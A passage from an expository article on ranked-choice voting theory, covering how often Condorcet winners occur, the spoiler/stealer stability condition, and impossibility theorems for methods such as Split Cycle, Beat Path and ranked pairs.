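| Online polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |

Scottish council elections had seven candidates on average. If ballots were random, 37% of seven-candidate elections would have no Condorcet winner. But across the US, Australian and Scottish elections, all three methods would have picked the same single winner in 1,920 of 1,936 cases.

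The two US exceptions are the Oakland election and a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis. In Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Each of the three also beat both remaining candidates. Top Cycle and the Banks set would elect all three, while Split Cycle would elect only Arab. Worlobah won the actual election, which used instant runoff.

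Surveys make it possible to study countries that don't use ranked ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties. They found that a cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011.

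A survey covers only a sample of voters, so Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample had such a cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Weighting also produced cycles in 11% of the redrawn samples for Croatia's 2007 election. Four elections had a cycle below the Condorcet winner, but such a cycle does not change the winner under any of the three methods.

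Barbaro and Kurella suggest that voters rarely produce cycles because a few political divisions, or even one, shape most of their preferences. Online polls about films or meeting times have no such structure and are often small. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Ties between two options are also common in groups of that size, and a tie can prevent a Condorcet winner without any cycle.

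Polls with more voters are more likely to have a Condorcet winner. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, studied its non-political polls in 2024. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, he found a Condorcet winner in 83% of those with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

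## Whether a winner survives when a candidate it beats joins

Top Cycle, the Banks set and Split Cycle sometimes leave several winners where Beat Path or ranked pairs would leave one. But unlike those two methods, they guarantee that a winner still wins when a candidate it beats joins the race.

### Spoilers and stealers

In the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, George W. Bush got 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Most voters preferred Gore to Nader, but Nader's candidacy probably made Gore lose, because enough of Nader's voters would otherwise have chosen Gore over Bush.

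Ranked ballots do not remove the problem. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a simplified version of Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, with a Republican r, a Democrat d and a Progressive p.

| Voters | 37 | 29 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | r | d | p |
| Second choice | d | p | d |
| Third choice | p | r | r |

If only d and p run, d wins by 66 to 34. Since d also beats r by 63 to 37, d is the Condorcet winner when all three run. But d has the fewest first places, so instant runoff eliminates d, and p then beats r by 63 to 37. In the real election too, instant runoff would have elected Andy Montroll if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run.

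Independence of clones does not rule this out. The Republican is not a clone of anybody on these ballots, and instant runoff, which is independent of clones, still lets r change the result. Holliday and Pacuit therefore define the problem by what happens between the two candidates concerned. Suppose that a would win if b were not running, and that a beats b. If a loses once b joins, there are two possibilities:

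- b **spoils** the election for a if b loses too.
- b **steals** the election from a if b wins.

A method satisfies **stability for winners** if a candidate *a* that wins without *b*, and beats *b* head-to-head, always still wins when *b* joins. If *a* stops winning, *b* is a stealer if it wins and a spoiler if it loses, so a method is stable exactly when it allows neither. Winning includes being one of several tied winners.

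We can say that a candidate a has a claim to win under a voting method if a beats some candidate b and would win if b were not running. Holliday and Pacuit call such a candidate "Condorcetian" because the condition extends a property of Condorcet winners, who remain Condorcet winners when a candidate they beat joins. Stability requires a method to elect every candidate who has a claim under that method.

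The condition is a test of methods and does not show who deserves to win a particular election. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's second choice would win if the dictator's favourite did not run, so the second choice has a claim to win under the condition if a majority prefers that candidate to the favourite. But this is no reason to elect the second choice when a third candidate is the Condorcet winner.

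### Checking an election

To look for spoilers and stealers, we delete each candidate in turn from the ballots and find the winners among the rest, which takes four recounts for Election 1. Any of these winners who beats the deleted candidate has a claim to win the full election.

| Deleted | Top Cycle | Banks set | Split Cycle | Who beats the deleted candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | D | D | B |
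| B | A | A | A | C, D |
| C | A, B, D | A, B, D | D | A, D |
| D | A, B, C | A, B, C | A | A |

Under each method, only A and D have claims. All three methods elect both of them in the full election, as stability requires. Top Cycle also elects B and C, and the Banks set also elects B, which stability allows.

It also does not guarantee that a sole winner remains the only winner. Without C, Split Cycle elects only D. When C joins, D still wins, but A also wins because the new path A→C→B cancels B's win over A.

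The recounts assume that if one candidate had never run, voters would have ranked the others in the same order. In a real election, a candidate's entry can also change the campaign and who turns out to vote.

### Why the three methods are stable

Suppose that a wins without b, and that b does not beat a.

If a wins under Top Cycle and beats b, a still wins after b joins. If a were outside the new Smith set, every member of that set would beat a, so b could not be a member. The set would then contain only candidates who were already running, and each would beat everyone outside it, so it would have been a dominating set before b joined. The old Smith set would lie inside it and so exclude a, which contradicts a having won before b joined.

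**The Banks set.** Before b joins, a heads some maximal chain. Only b might now fit into that chain, and it would have to go below a, because a beats b. If b fits, nobody else can join the longer chain, since they would already have fitted into the shorter one. So a still heads a maximal chain and stays in the Banks set.

Under Split Cycle, a candidate can defeat a only by beating a head-to-head, and b loses to a, so b does not defeat a. Adding b does not change the margins among the other candidates. If one of them beats a, the path of wins from a back to that candidate, which kept it from defeating a before, is still there with the same strength. So nobody defeats a, and a still wins.

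The proofs apply again each time a newcomer joins, so if a wins a small election and beats every later entrant, a also wins the larger one, whatever the order of entry.

### Combining two fields of candidates

Stability is closely related to a condition on how individuals choose. If a diner would choose the soup from the lunch menu and also from the dinner menu, we would expect them to choose it when the restaurant offers both menus together. The economist Amartya Sen called this condition gamma, and it is also known as expansion consistency. In voting, it means that a candidate who wins in each of two fields must also win in the combined field if voters' preferences stay the same.

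Sen's companion condition, alpha (also called contraction consistency), requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that includes it. Sen proved that a person's choices from a finite set of options come from a fixed preference relation exactly when they satisfy both conditions.

Voting methods cannot satisfy both contraction consistency, which requires a winner to keep winning when other candidates withdraw, and expansion consistency, which requires a candidate who wins in each of two sets of candidates to win when the sets are combined. If three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, all three candidates win by symmetry, but b loses to a if c withdraws. Holliday and colleagues conclude that contraction consistency is unacceptable for voting, whereas some reasonable methods satisfy expansion consistency.

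Binary expansion consistency is the special case in which the second field contains only a and the newcomer. For methods that decide two-candidate elections by majority, it is the same as stability for winners. If such a method satisfies it, any Condorcet winner is always among the method's winners. This is because we can start with the Condorcet winner and one rival and add the other rivals one at a time, and the Condorcet winner will survive each addition.

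Top Cycle and Split Cycle both satisfy the full condition. Under Top Cycle, if a wins in two fields, a can reach everyone in each field by following arrows, crossing ties where necessary, so a can also reach everyone in the combined field. Under Split Cycle, if a wins in two fields, any candidate in the combined field that beats a belongs to at least one of them, and the path that cancelled its win over a there still exists in the combined field.

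The Banks set satisfies only the binary condition. Holliday and Pacuit give an example from the computer scientist Felix Brandt with the following majority graph.

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, f, g |
| b | e, f |
| c | a, b, d, e, g |
| d | a, b, e, f |
| e | a, f, g |
| f | c, g |
| g | b, d |

In the field {a, b, c, e, f}, a heads the chain a over b over f. Neither c nor e can be added at the top of the chain, because c loses to f and e loses to b, so a is a Banks winner. In the field {a, d, f, g}, a heads the chain a over f over g. The only other candidate, d, loses to g, so a is again a Banks winner.

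Together the two fields contain all seven candidates, but a is not a Banks winner in the full election. The candidates whom a beats form the cycle b→f→g→b, so a chain headed by a can include at most two of them. Somebody can always go on top:

- d beats a, b and f.
- e beats a, f and g.
- c beats a, b and g.

The Banks set is {c, d, e, f}. In the smaller fields, a won because the candidate who could have topped the relevant chain was missing. Stability does not guarantee that a still wins here, because c, d and e all beat a.

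This failure matters if, for example, a committee finds that the same candidate wins on two shortlists and then merges the lists. Under the Banks set, that candidate can lose on the merged list. In Brandt's example, Top Cycle and the uncovered set elect *a*, and so does Split Cycle if *a* wins in both of the smaller fields.

### What changes when pairs are tied

The proofs of stability above assume only that b does not beat a, so they also work if a and b tie. Holliday and Pacuit call this version strong stability for winners. Georges Bordes had already described a principle of this kind in 1983, in which a newcomer cannot remove a winner it does not beat.

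The Schwartz set is stable in the ordinary sense but not in the strong sense. In an example with six voters, two submit nvwu, two wunv, one nuvw and one uvwn. Without n, there are two ballots each of vwu, wuv and uvw, so u, v and w form a symmetric cycle and all three win. When n joins, it beats v by 5 to 1 and ties u and w 3 to 3. No candidate beats n, so the Schwartz set is now n alone, even though u and w did not lose to n. Top Cycle, the Banks set and Split Cycle keep both u and w.

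Holliday and Pacuit show that this conflict is unavoidable. Any anonymous and neutral method must elect u, v and w before n joins. Once n joins, strong stability requires the method to keep u, but choosing only from the Schwartz set requires dropping u. They keep strong stability because n's only path to u goes through v and w, and they do not accept indirect defeats.

A committee could reasonably disagree, because n is the only candidate in this election without a loss, and it seems odd to leave n tied with candidates who have one.

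### Why not forbid every change caused by a loser?

One broader definition counts b as a spoiler whenever a would win without b and both lose when b joins, even if b beats a. Holliday and Pacuit reject this definition because of an election in which two voters rank the candidates bac, three rank them acb and four rank them cba.

| Pair | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| c→b | 7–2 | 5 |
| b→a | 6–3 | 3 |
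| a→c | 5–4 | 1 |

If only a and c run, a wins by 5 to 4. When b joins, there is a cycle, and Split Cycle, Beat Path, ranked pairs and minimax all elect c, who has the smallest loss. So b changes the winner from a to c without winning itself. Holliday and Pacuit think c is the right choice and a has no grounds for complaint, because twice as many voters prefer b to a as the reverse.

Another definition adds that the voters who prefer b to c must also prefer a to c, so that b appears to take support from a. This condition does not rule out the example, because the only voters who prefer b to c are the two bac voters, and they also prefer a to c.

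Anyone who accepts the verdict on these nine ballots has to reject several stronger conditions, such as strong candidate stability, which implies that a candidate who would lose anyway must not affect whether anyone else wins. Stability for winners is weaker because it depends on the majority preference between a and b.

### How minimax, Beat Path and ranked pairs fail

Minimax can elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate. In the earlier example, it elects d, who loses to a, b and c by one vote each. All three would have won if d had not run.

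Beat Path fails this condition in Election 1, where it elects only D. Without D, it would elect A, who beats D. A supporter of Beat Path can point out that D also has a claim to win, since D beats C by 26 to 16 and would win without C. A method that elects only one candidate here must leave out A or D.

This defence does not apply when only one candidate has a claim. Suppose the majority graph of Election 1 stays the same but the margins become 12 for D→C, 10 for A→C, 8 for C→B, 6 for B→A, 4 for A→D and 2 for D→B. A has a claim because A still wins without D and still beats D. Nobody else has one. D no longer wins without C, because B then has the smallest loss. Beat Path still elects D alone, because the path D→C→B→A has strength 6, while A's strongest path to D is the direct win of 4. Split Cycle elects both A and D, and ranked pairs elects A.

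Beat Path also allows spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit construct an election in which b joins and makes a lose, even though a beats b by the largest margin in the election. The new winner, c, loses head-to-head to a and to every other candidate except b.

Ranked pairs goes through the wins from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The winner is the candidate with no kept win against it. The following order of wins comes from an example by Holliday and Pacuit, with margins added.

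| Win | Margin | Without b | With b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | 20 | – | kept |
| a→e | 18 | kept | kept |
| b→e | 16 | – | kept |
| c→b | 14 | – | kept |
| e→c | 12 | kept | skipped |
| c→d | 10 | kept | kept |
| d→a | 8 | skipped | kept |
| a→c | 6 | kept | skipped |
| e→d | 4 | kept | skipped |
| d→b | 2 | – | kept |

Without b, the method skips d's win over a because it would complete the cycle a→e→c→d→a, so a wins. When b joins, the method skips e's win over c because it would complete the cycle c→b→e→c. It then keeps d's win over a and therefore skips a's win over c. So c wins, although a beats c and is the only candidate with a claim to win, since it won without b and beats b. Split Cycle elects a without b, and both a and c with b.

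Unlike Beat Path, ranked pairs never allows stealers in uniquely weighted elections, as Holliday and Pacuit prove. In these elections, only a losing newcomer can cause a failure.

### How much rare failures matter

No Condorcet method can fail stability in an election that has a Condorcet winner. Suppose c is the Condorcet winner and a beats b. Then b is not c, so c would still be the Condorcet winner without b. If a wins without b, a must therefore be c, which also wins when b joins. In Todd and Volić's data, 16 of the 1,936 public elections had no Condorcet winner, so Beat Path and ranked pairs could not have failed stability in the other 1,920.

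The two US cases, in Oakland and Minneapolis, were not failures either. Each had a three-candidate cycle with different margins, and in such cycles Beat Path and ranked pairs agree with Split Cycle. Under Beat Path, a newcomer outside the Smith set never affects the winners. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists this property as Smith-IIA, a limited form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

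Spoilers seem to be uncommon even under instant runoff. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) cites research by McCune and Wilson that found the spoiler effect in two of 170 US ranked-choice elections. In one well-known case, the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, instant runoff elected the Democrat. On the same ballots, the Republican Begich would have won if his fellow Republican Palin had not run, even though a majority ranked Begich above Palin.

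Holliday and Pacuit reply that only the elections where two methods disagree matter in choosing between them. They compare this to choosing between two equally priced insurance policies, where it makes no sense to ignore differences in coverage because accidents are rare. They simulated elections with four candidates and between 10 and about 5,000 voters, using four models of how people vote. When Beat Path and Split Cycle disagreed, Beat Path failed strong stability in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the number of voters.

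This comparison favours Split Cycle, because only Beat Path is meant to choose one winner. No anonymous and neutral method can be stable and always choose a single winner in uniquely weighted elections. Holliday and Pacuit therefore propose a weaker condition for methods that include a tie-break: if any candidates have claims, the winner must be one of them. Their own method, Stable Voting, chooses among the Split Cycle winners and satisfies this condition. When they compared it with Beat Path, Beat Path failed a slightly stronger version of the condition in 10% to 59% of the cases where the two gave different results.

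These percentages apply to few elections. In large random elections with four candidates, Split Cycle leaves two winners about 1% of the time, and Beat Path disagrees with it only then, so Beat Path fails stability about as often. Holliday and Pacuit also worry that possible candidates may stay out of close races for fear of being spoilers. This is a serious problem under plurality voting, where the danger is easy to foresee. It is probably smaller under Beat Path or ranked pairs, because a candidate would have to predict a cycle and the order of its margins.

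### Whether a claim should survive a new cycle

A more basic objection is that a newcomer brings new evidence, even if it loses. The ballots now show how b compares with everyone else, which can change how we interpret the other results. In the ranked pairs example, b's entry reveals a cycle that casts doubt on e's win over c. Split Cycle also uses this kind of evidence, but only to cancel defeats. A critic may ask why a new cycle can make c a winner but cannot count against a.

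Holliday and Pacuit's answer depends on their view that defeat is direct, meaning that a loses only if some candidate defeats a. Adding b does not change the voters' preferences between a and the other candidates, so if none of them had a good enough case against a before, b's entry does not strengthen that case. Nor does b have a case of its own, because a beats b. In *Stable Voting*, they treat the fact that a wins without b and beats b as a reason to elect a that only a rival's claim can outweigh.

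In *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (2016), the psychologist Richard Darlington argues instead that a method should elect the candidate who would become the Condorcet winner with the least change to the votes. In his example, 605 villagers choose a mayor. Candidates A, B and C each want a new park in a different place, while D wants to study the question further. C beats A by 201 votes, A beats B by 201 and B beats C by 203. A, B and C each beat D by only one vote.

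Minimax elects D. D would beat everyone if a single voter moved D from last place to first, whereas any other candidate would need more than 100 voters to change their ballots. But without D, minimax would elect A and B, who both beat D, so D steals the election from them. Split Cycle elects A and B instead.

Darlington's example shows how much stability can depend on one vote. If one voter changes as he describes, all three methods switch to electing D alone. Someone who sees the ballots as a noisy sample of opinion has good reason to prefer D. The case for stability is stronger if an election is a decision by the people who voted. On that view, a one-vote majority is enough, and D's supporters would have to explain why D should win after losing every comparison.

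### Protection against sharing the win

Under stability, a winner still wins when a candidate it beats joins, but it may have to share first place. Döring and colleagues consider a different condition, independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives. It requires that adding a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same existing candidate never change the set of winners. Without this condition, people could nominate hopeless candidates to influence the result. Split Cycle, Beat Path, ranked pairs and Stable Voting violate it, while Döring and colleagues' own method, River, satisfies it in uniquely weighted elections.

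Under Split Cycle, a sole winner can end up tied when a candidate it beats joins. For example, nine voters cast three BADC ballots, three DCBA, two ADCB and one DACB, so every voter ranks D above C. Without C, A beats D by 1, D beats B by 3 and B beats A by 3, and D is the only winner. When C joins, A beats C by 3 and C beats B by 3. These two wins form a path from A to B as strong as B's win over A, so B no longer defeats A, and A and D tie.

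D is still a winner, as stability requires. But if the committee breaks the tie by lot, A has an even chance of winning the office, which D would have won outright if C had not run.

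## Why stability rules out a guaranteed single winner

When C joins the other three candidates in Election 1, Split Cycle goes from electing D alone to electing A and D. Any other stable method that treats three-candidate cycles in the usual way also has to elect both.

### The forced tie in Election 1

Without D, the candidates form a cycle in which A beats C by 12 votes, C beats B by 8 and B beats A by 4. A has the largest win and the smallest loss, so A wins. A also beats D, by 22 to 20, so stability requires A to win when D joins.

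Without C, the cycle is A→D→B→A, with margins of 2, 6 and 4. D has the largest win and the smallest loss, so D wins. D beats C by 26 to 16, so D must also win when C joins. Both arguments concern the same 42 ballots, so A and D must both win Election 1.

Besides stability, the argument uses only what Holliday and Pacuit call the triangle property. Under this property, a candidate with both the largest win and the smallest loss in a three-candidate cycle with different margins must be among the winners. It does not apply if one candidate has the largest win and another the smallest loss. Every margin-based method Holliday and Pacuit know of satisfies the property, including the Borda count, which gives points for places on the ballot and is not a Condorcet method.

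Minimax, Beat Path, ranked pairs and Split Cycle go further and always elect the candidate with the smallest loss in such a cycle. If a stable method does this, A and D must tie whenever A→D is the smallest win in the cycle A→D→B→A and B→A is the smallest win in A→C→B→A. Split Cycle leaves two winners in 104 orders of the six wins, and both conditions hold in 48 of them. In the other 56, at most one candidate has a claim to win, so stability alone does not explain the tie.

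Election 2 has the same majority graph, but no candidate has a claim. D wins without A, A wins without B, B wins without C, and C wins without D, but each of these winners loses head-to-head to the removed candidate. Stability therefore does not prevent Split Cycle from electing C alone.

### The general theorem

A method could avoid the tie in Election 1 by treating cycles in an unusual way, such as electing the candidate with the largest loss. This does not help in general, because Holliday and colleagues prove that no voting method for elections with up to four candidates satisfies anonymity, neutrality, quasi-resoluteness and binary expansion consistency together. Under their version of binary expansion consistency, a winner x is guaranteed to keep winning when y enters only if x is the sole winner in a two-candidate election against y.

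Under majority rule, this condition amounts to stability. The theorem does not assume majority rule, so it also covers methods that elect the candidate with fewer votes when only two run, as well as methods that use ballot information other than the margins, such as the number of first places.

### A proof by hand

The proof is short enough to do by hand if we make two more assumptions. The first, homogeneity, is that copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the winners. The second is that removing one copy of every possible ranking does not change the winners, since together these ballots favour no candidate.

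Suppose the method elects a when four voters all prefer a to b. The two assumptions then imply that it elects the majority's choice in every two-candidate election the proof needs. If the method instead elects b when all four voters prefer a, we can reverse all the ballots below and use the same argument.

Suppose that 44 voters submit abc, 36 submit cab, 12 submit bca and 4 submit cba. Then a beats b by 64, b beats c by 16 and c beats a by 8, forming a cycle. By quasi-resoluteness, one candidate wins, but we do not know which. Whichever candidate wins, we can add a fourth candidate, d, who forms a scaled copy of the cycle with two of the original candidates and takes the winner's position in that copy.

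| Winner of the first cycle | Second cycle | Scale | d must also beat | Winners among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | d→c 32, c→a 8, a→d 4 | 1/2 | b | a and d |
| b | b→d 512, d→a 128, a→b 64 | 8 | c | b and d |
| c | b→c 16, c→d 4, d→b 2 | 1/4 | a | c and d |

In the first row, a wins the first cycle and beats d, so by stability a must still win when d joins. The position of d in the second cycle is the same as that of a in the first, so d wins the second cycle by neutrality and homogeneity. Since d beats b, d must still win when b joins. So a and d both win an election in which all the margins are different, which contradicts quasi-resoluteness. The same argument works for the other two rows.

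The scales are chosen so that the pair the two cycles share has the same margin in both. In the first row, for example, c beats a by 8 in each cycle. Holliday and colleagues write out ballots ranking all four candidates that produce both cycles, using 96 voters in the first and third cases and 768 in the second. They add complete sets of rankings to the smaller elections so that the numbers of voters match.

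Their ballots also ensure that, within any group of two or more candidates, no two have the same number of first places, second places and so on, or the same Borda score. The hand proof therefore also applies to methods that guarantee a single winner only when there are also no ties of these kinds, such as plurality voting, the Borda count and instant runoff.

### From ballots to margin graphs

Without the two extra assumptions, the method's choice could change with the size of the margins or the number of voters, which leaves too many cases to check by hand. Even a computer cannot search all the ballots directly. With only six voters and four candidates, there are more than 191 million ways to fill in the ballots, or 19,941 if we ignore the names of voters and candidates.

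Holliday and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to margin graphs. They choose one standard set of ballots for each margin graph. Given any method F, they define a new method that elects whoever F would elect on the standard ballots for the election's margin graph. This new method depends only on the margins. If F satisfies the four conditions, the new method should too, so it is enough to rule out methods that use only the margins.

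This works only if the standard ballots behave well when we rename or delete candidates. Debord's construction, which produced the ballots for Election 1, doesn't meet this condition because it lists the remaining candidates in a fixed order. If we rename the candidates in the margin graph and construct the ballots again, the new ballots are generally not the original ones with the names changed.

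The new construction starts with the same number of copies of every possible ranking, so all the margins are zero. To make x beat y, we swap x and y on some of the ballots that rank y first and x second. For Election 1, we can start with 12 copies of each of the 24 rankings, or 288 ballots. For A's win over C, we change 12 CABD ballots to ACBD and 12 CADB ballots to ACDB. Each swap adds 2 to the margin, so A beats C by 48. For A's win over D, we change two copies each of DABC and DACB, which gives a margin of 8. All the margins are four times those in Election 1, which does not affect the proof as long as we use the same multiple everywhere.

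This construction treats all candidates alike, so renaming them causes no problem. Deleting a candidate causes no problem either. If we delete D, DABC and ADBC both become ABC, so the swap that made A beat D disappears. The swaps among A, B and C remain, and the resulting ballots are exactly the standard ones for the smaller margin graph.

### The computer search

The search covers margin graphs with two, three or four candidates in which the margins are all different and come from 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. If graphs that differ only in the candidates' names count as one, there are 6 with two candidates, 160 with three and 1,920 with four. For each candidate in each graph, the program has a variable that is true if the candidate wins, which makes 8,172 variables.

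It then writes the conditions as a logical formula. Each graph must have exactly one winner. If x wins after y is deleted, and x wins the two-candidate election against y, then x must also win the larger election. The program uses margin graphs without regard to names, so anonymity and neutrality are already built in. The resulting formula has 38,092 clauses that must all be true at once.

A SAT solver searches for values of the variables that make every clause true, or proves that none exist. Here none exist, so no method that uses only the margins satisfies the conditions. Together with the reduction to margin graphs, this proves the theorem for all methods.

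Holliday and colleagues tried to extract a proof that a person could read. They removed graphs one at a time, keeping only those needed for the contradiction. This reduced the 2,086 graphs to 716, which is still too many to work through.

The solver's answer is only useful if the conditions were translated into clauses correctly. The proof therefore uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, to verify for the 716 graphs that any method satisfying the conditions would give a solution to the formula. Lean had no SAT solver of its own at the time, so several standard solvers were run on the formula separately, and all found no solution. The Lean check does not cover the reduction from ballots to margin graphs, which has a conventional written proof.

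### Why smaller elections escape

The theorem requires at least four candidates. With three, Beat Path, minimax, ranked pairs and Split Cycle satisfy all the conditions. They satisfy stability because if x wins a two-candidate election and beats the newcomer y head-to-head, x is the Condorcet winner of the three-candidate election, and all four methods elect x.

The impossibility result also needs at least 11 voters. With fewer, the six margins among four candidates cannot all be different, so quasi-resoluteness requires nothing in four-candidate elections, and Split Cycle satisfies the conditions. The proof uses elections with 288 voters. The smallest number of voters that makes the conditions incompatible is therefore between 11 and 288, and Holliday and colleagues leave finding it to future research.

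A committee of ten can therefore use a method that satisfies all four conditions, but only because the conditions never require a single winner from four candidates when so few people vote.

### Limiting the number of winners

Quasi-resoluteness doesn't apply to elections with tied or equal margins. Holliday and colleagues define another condition, alpha-resoluteness, that allows several winners in any election. It requires that if x wins without y and would be the only winner in a two-candidate election against y, then adding y must not increase the number of winners. The name comes from Sen's alpha, a condition that implies alpha-resoluteness.

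Split Cycle violates this condition in Election 1, where adding C increases the number of winners from one to two even though D beats C. Top Cycle violates it too, because it elects three candidates without C and four with C. The Banks set has the same three winners with and without C, but Holliday and colleagues give a larger example in which adding a beaten candidate increases the number of Banks winners from three to four.

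Alpha-resoluteness and binary expansion consistency are provably incompatible for anonymous and neutral methods with up to six candidates, if the method picks a single winner in every two-candidate election that isn't tied. With up to five candidates, some method satisfies all of these conditions.

A proof with seven candidates can be done by hand. The full example has eight, but no step uses more than seven at once. There are three interchangeable candidates a₁, a₂ and a₃, two interchangeable candidates c₁ and c₂, and the individual candidates b, d and e. The 18 voters form three groups of six:

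- Six rank e first, then the a's, b, the c's and d.
- Six rank d first, then b, e, the c's and the a's.
- Six rank the c's first, then d, the a's, b and e.

Within each group, the ballots rotate the order of the a's and alternate the order of the c's, so no member of either set has an advantage over the others. Every margin between candidates who are not interchangeable is 6.

| Candidate | Beats |
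|---|---|
| Each a | b |
| b | the c's, e |
| Each c | the a's, d |
| d | the a's, b, e |
| e | the a's, the c's |

Suppose the method elects the majority winner when there are two candidates. If it elects the minority winner, we reverse the ballots.

In the election among a₁, b and c₁, the ballots form a symmetric cycle, so all three win. Now a₂ and a₃ join. Since c₁ beats both, c₁ must still win, and alpha-resoluteness allows at most three winners. The a's are interchangeable, so either all of them win or none do. If all did, there would be at least four winners including c₁, so none of them wins. This leaves two possibilities:

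1. **Only c₁ wins.** Now d joins. Since c₁ beats d, c₁ still wins. But d also wins, because d wins the symmetric cycle with b and c₁ and beats all the a's. The number of winners has risen from one to two, which alpha-resoluteness forbids.
2. **Both b and c₁ win.** Now c₂ joins. Since b beats c₂, b still wins, and there can be at most two winners. The c's win together or not at all, and so do the a's, so b must be the only winner. Next, e joins. Since b beats e, b still wins. But e also wins, because e wins the symmetric cycle with a₁ and b and beats the other a's and both c's. The number of winners has again risen from one to two.

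The computer proof for six candidates needs only majority graphs. There are 75 majority graphs without ties for two to six candidates, if graphs that differ only in the candidates' names are counted once. Nine of them are enough for a contradiction. Even so, a written version of the proof might need 20 uses of binary expansion consistency and 30 of alpha-resoluteness.

The same kind of search found the method that works with up to five candidates. Copeland's method, a familiar one that elects the candidates with the most wins minus losses, satisfies both conditions with up to four candidates if the number of voters is odd, but it fails with five.

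The other conditions are easy to satisfy if untied two-candidate elections don't need a single winner. A method that always elects every candidate satisfies them, because no candidate ever wins a two-candidate election alone. A less trivial method considers only the candidates whom no other candidate Pareto-dominates, and elects those who Pareto-dominate the most others. It elects both candidates in a two-candidate election unless the vote is unanimous.

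If we instead drop binary expansion consistency, no one yet knows whether any method satisfies the remaining conditions for every number of candidates. Holliday and colleagues have shown by search that some methods do for up to seven.

### More voters do not make the ties disappear

A method can fail quasi-resoluteness and still produce ties only very rarely, as the Borda count does. If a beats b by 2, b beats c by 4 and c beats a by 6, then b and c have the same Borda score, although all the margins are different. Such ties become very unlikely as the number of voters grows.

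A method satisfies asymptotic resolvability if, for a given number of candidates, the share of elections with several winners goes to zero as the number of voters increases. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no method with both stability and the triangle property satisfies this for four or more candidates. The Borda count has the triangle property and satisfies asymptotic resolvability, so it must violate stability.

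The tie between A and D in Election 1 depends only on which candidate wins each pair and on the order of the margins. By Harrison-Trainor's theorem, which answered a question from Holliday and Pacuit, no such pattern of wins and margin order becomes vanishingly rare in large random elections. Every election with Election 1's pattern has at least two winners under these methods, so the share of elections with more than one winner cannot go to zero.

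As the number of voters grows, the margins approach a bell-shaped distribution, which explains why his theorem is true. The distribution also gets wider, but multiplying all the margins by the same number does not change their order or which candidates win. The distribution gives some probability to every direction, including the cyclic ones, although Harrison-Trainor shows that more cyclic results are less likely.

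With five or more candidates, we can start with A, B, C and D and add others who lose to all four. By stability, A and D still win after each addition. Harrison-Trainor's theorem applies to the larger arrangement too.

We do not need the triangle property for methods that use only the order of the margins. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024) shows that if such a method leaves several winners in any arrangement with no ties and no equal margins, it is not asymptotically resolvable. By the four-candidate theorem, every anonymous, neutral and stable method leaves several winners in at least one such arrangement.

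Harrison-Trainor assumes that every ranking is equally likely, which is unrealistic. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) studies models that start with any collection of ballots and add random noise. It covers methods whose result can change only when the numbers of ballots cross certain boundaries, such as the point where two margins are equal. Any such method that can leave several winners when the numbers are not on a boundary also fails resolvability in these models.

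However, persistent ties do not occur in every kind of electorate. If a large electorate clearly favours one candidate over each of the others, random noise will almost never remove the Condorcet winner, and all three methods will elect that candidate alone. Stability also seems to add few ties in simulations. With seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, Holliday and Pacuit found that Split Cycle left several winners in only about 1% more elections than Beat Path.

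### One more ballot

A committee might accept ties if one more voter could always settle them. Single-voter resolvability requires that each tied winner could become the only winner with one added ballot. A method with stability and the triangle property cannot satisfy this condition either.

To prove it, we count every ballot in Election 1 twice. The margins become 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4. A new ballot changes each margin by only one, which is too little to reverse a win or change the order of the margins. So A and D must both win, however the new voter votes.

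Split Cycle can fail the condition with as few as five voters. The documentation for pref-voting, Holliday and Pacuit's software for studying voting methods, gives an example that we can write as the ballots xzyw, ywxz, yxzw, zwxy and zwxy. Candidate z beats w by 3 votes, and every other margin is 1. Split Cycle elects x, y and z.

No new ballot can make y the only winner. To eliminate x, the new voter must rank w above x, since every other candidate loses to x and one ballot can't turn a loss into a win. To eliminate z, the voter must rank x above z. But with a ballot that ranks w above x and x above z, w beats x by 2, x beats z by 2, and z's win over w falls to 2. These three wins form a cycle with equal margins, so Split Cycle discards them all, and x and z remain undefeated.

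Two voters are enough to show this for Top Cycle. In an example on pref-voting's *Top Cycle* page, the ballots are bca and cab, and all three candidates win. Adding one ballot cannot make a the only winner, because a would have to beat both rivals, and one ballot can only reduce its two-vote deficit against c to one.

Holliday and Pacuit see no reason to require that one added voter always be able to break a tie, and they suspect that rejectability better captures the idea of narrowing a tie to one winner. A committee therefore still needs a tie-break, because calling in one absent member may not settle the election.

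### Giving up one of the conditions

The four conditions of the main theorem are incompatible, but any three of them can be satisfied together.

| Condition given up | Methods that satisfy the others |
|---|---|
| Quasi-resoluteness | Top Cycle, Banks set, Split Cycle |
| Binary expansion consistency | Beat Path, ranked pairs, minimax |
| Neutrality | Fixed-order rule |
| Anonymity | Fixed-order rule using one voter's ballot as the order |

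We can also weaken a condition instead of dropping it, as Holliday and Pacuit do with stability in Stable Voting.

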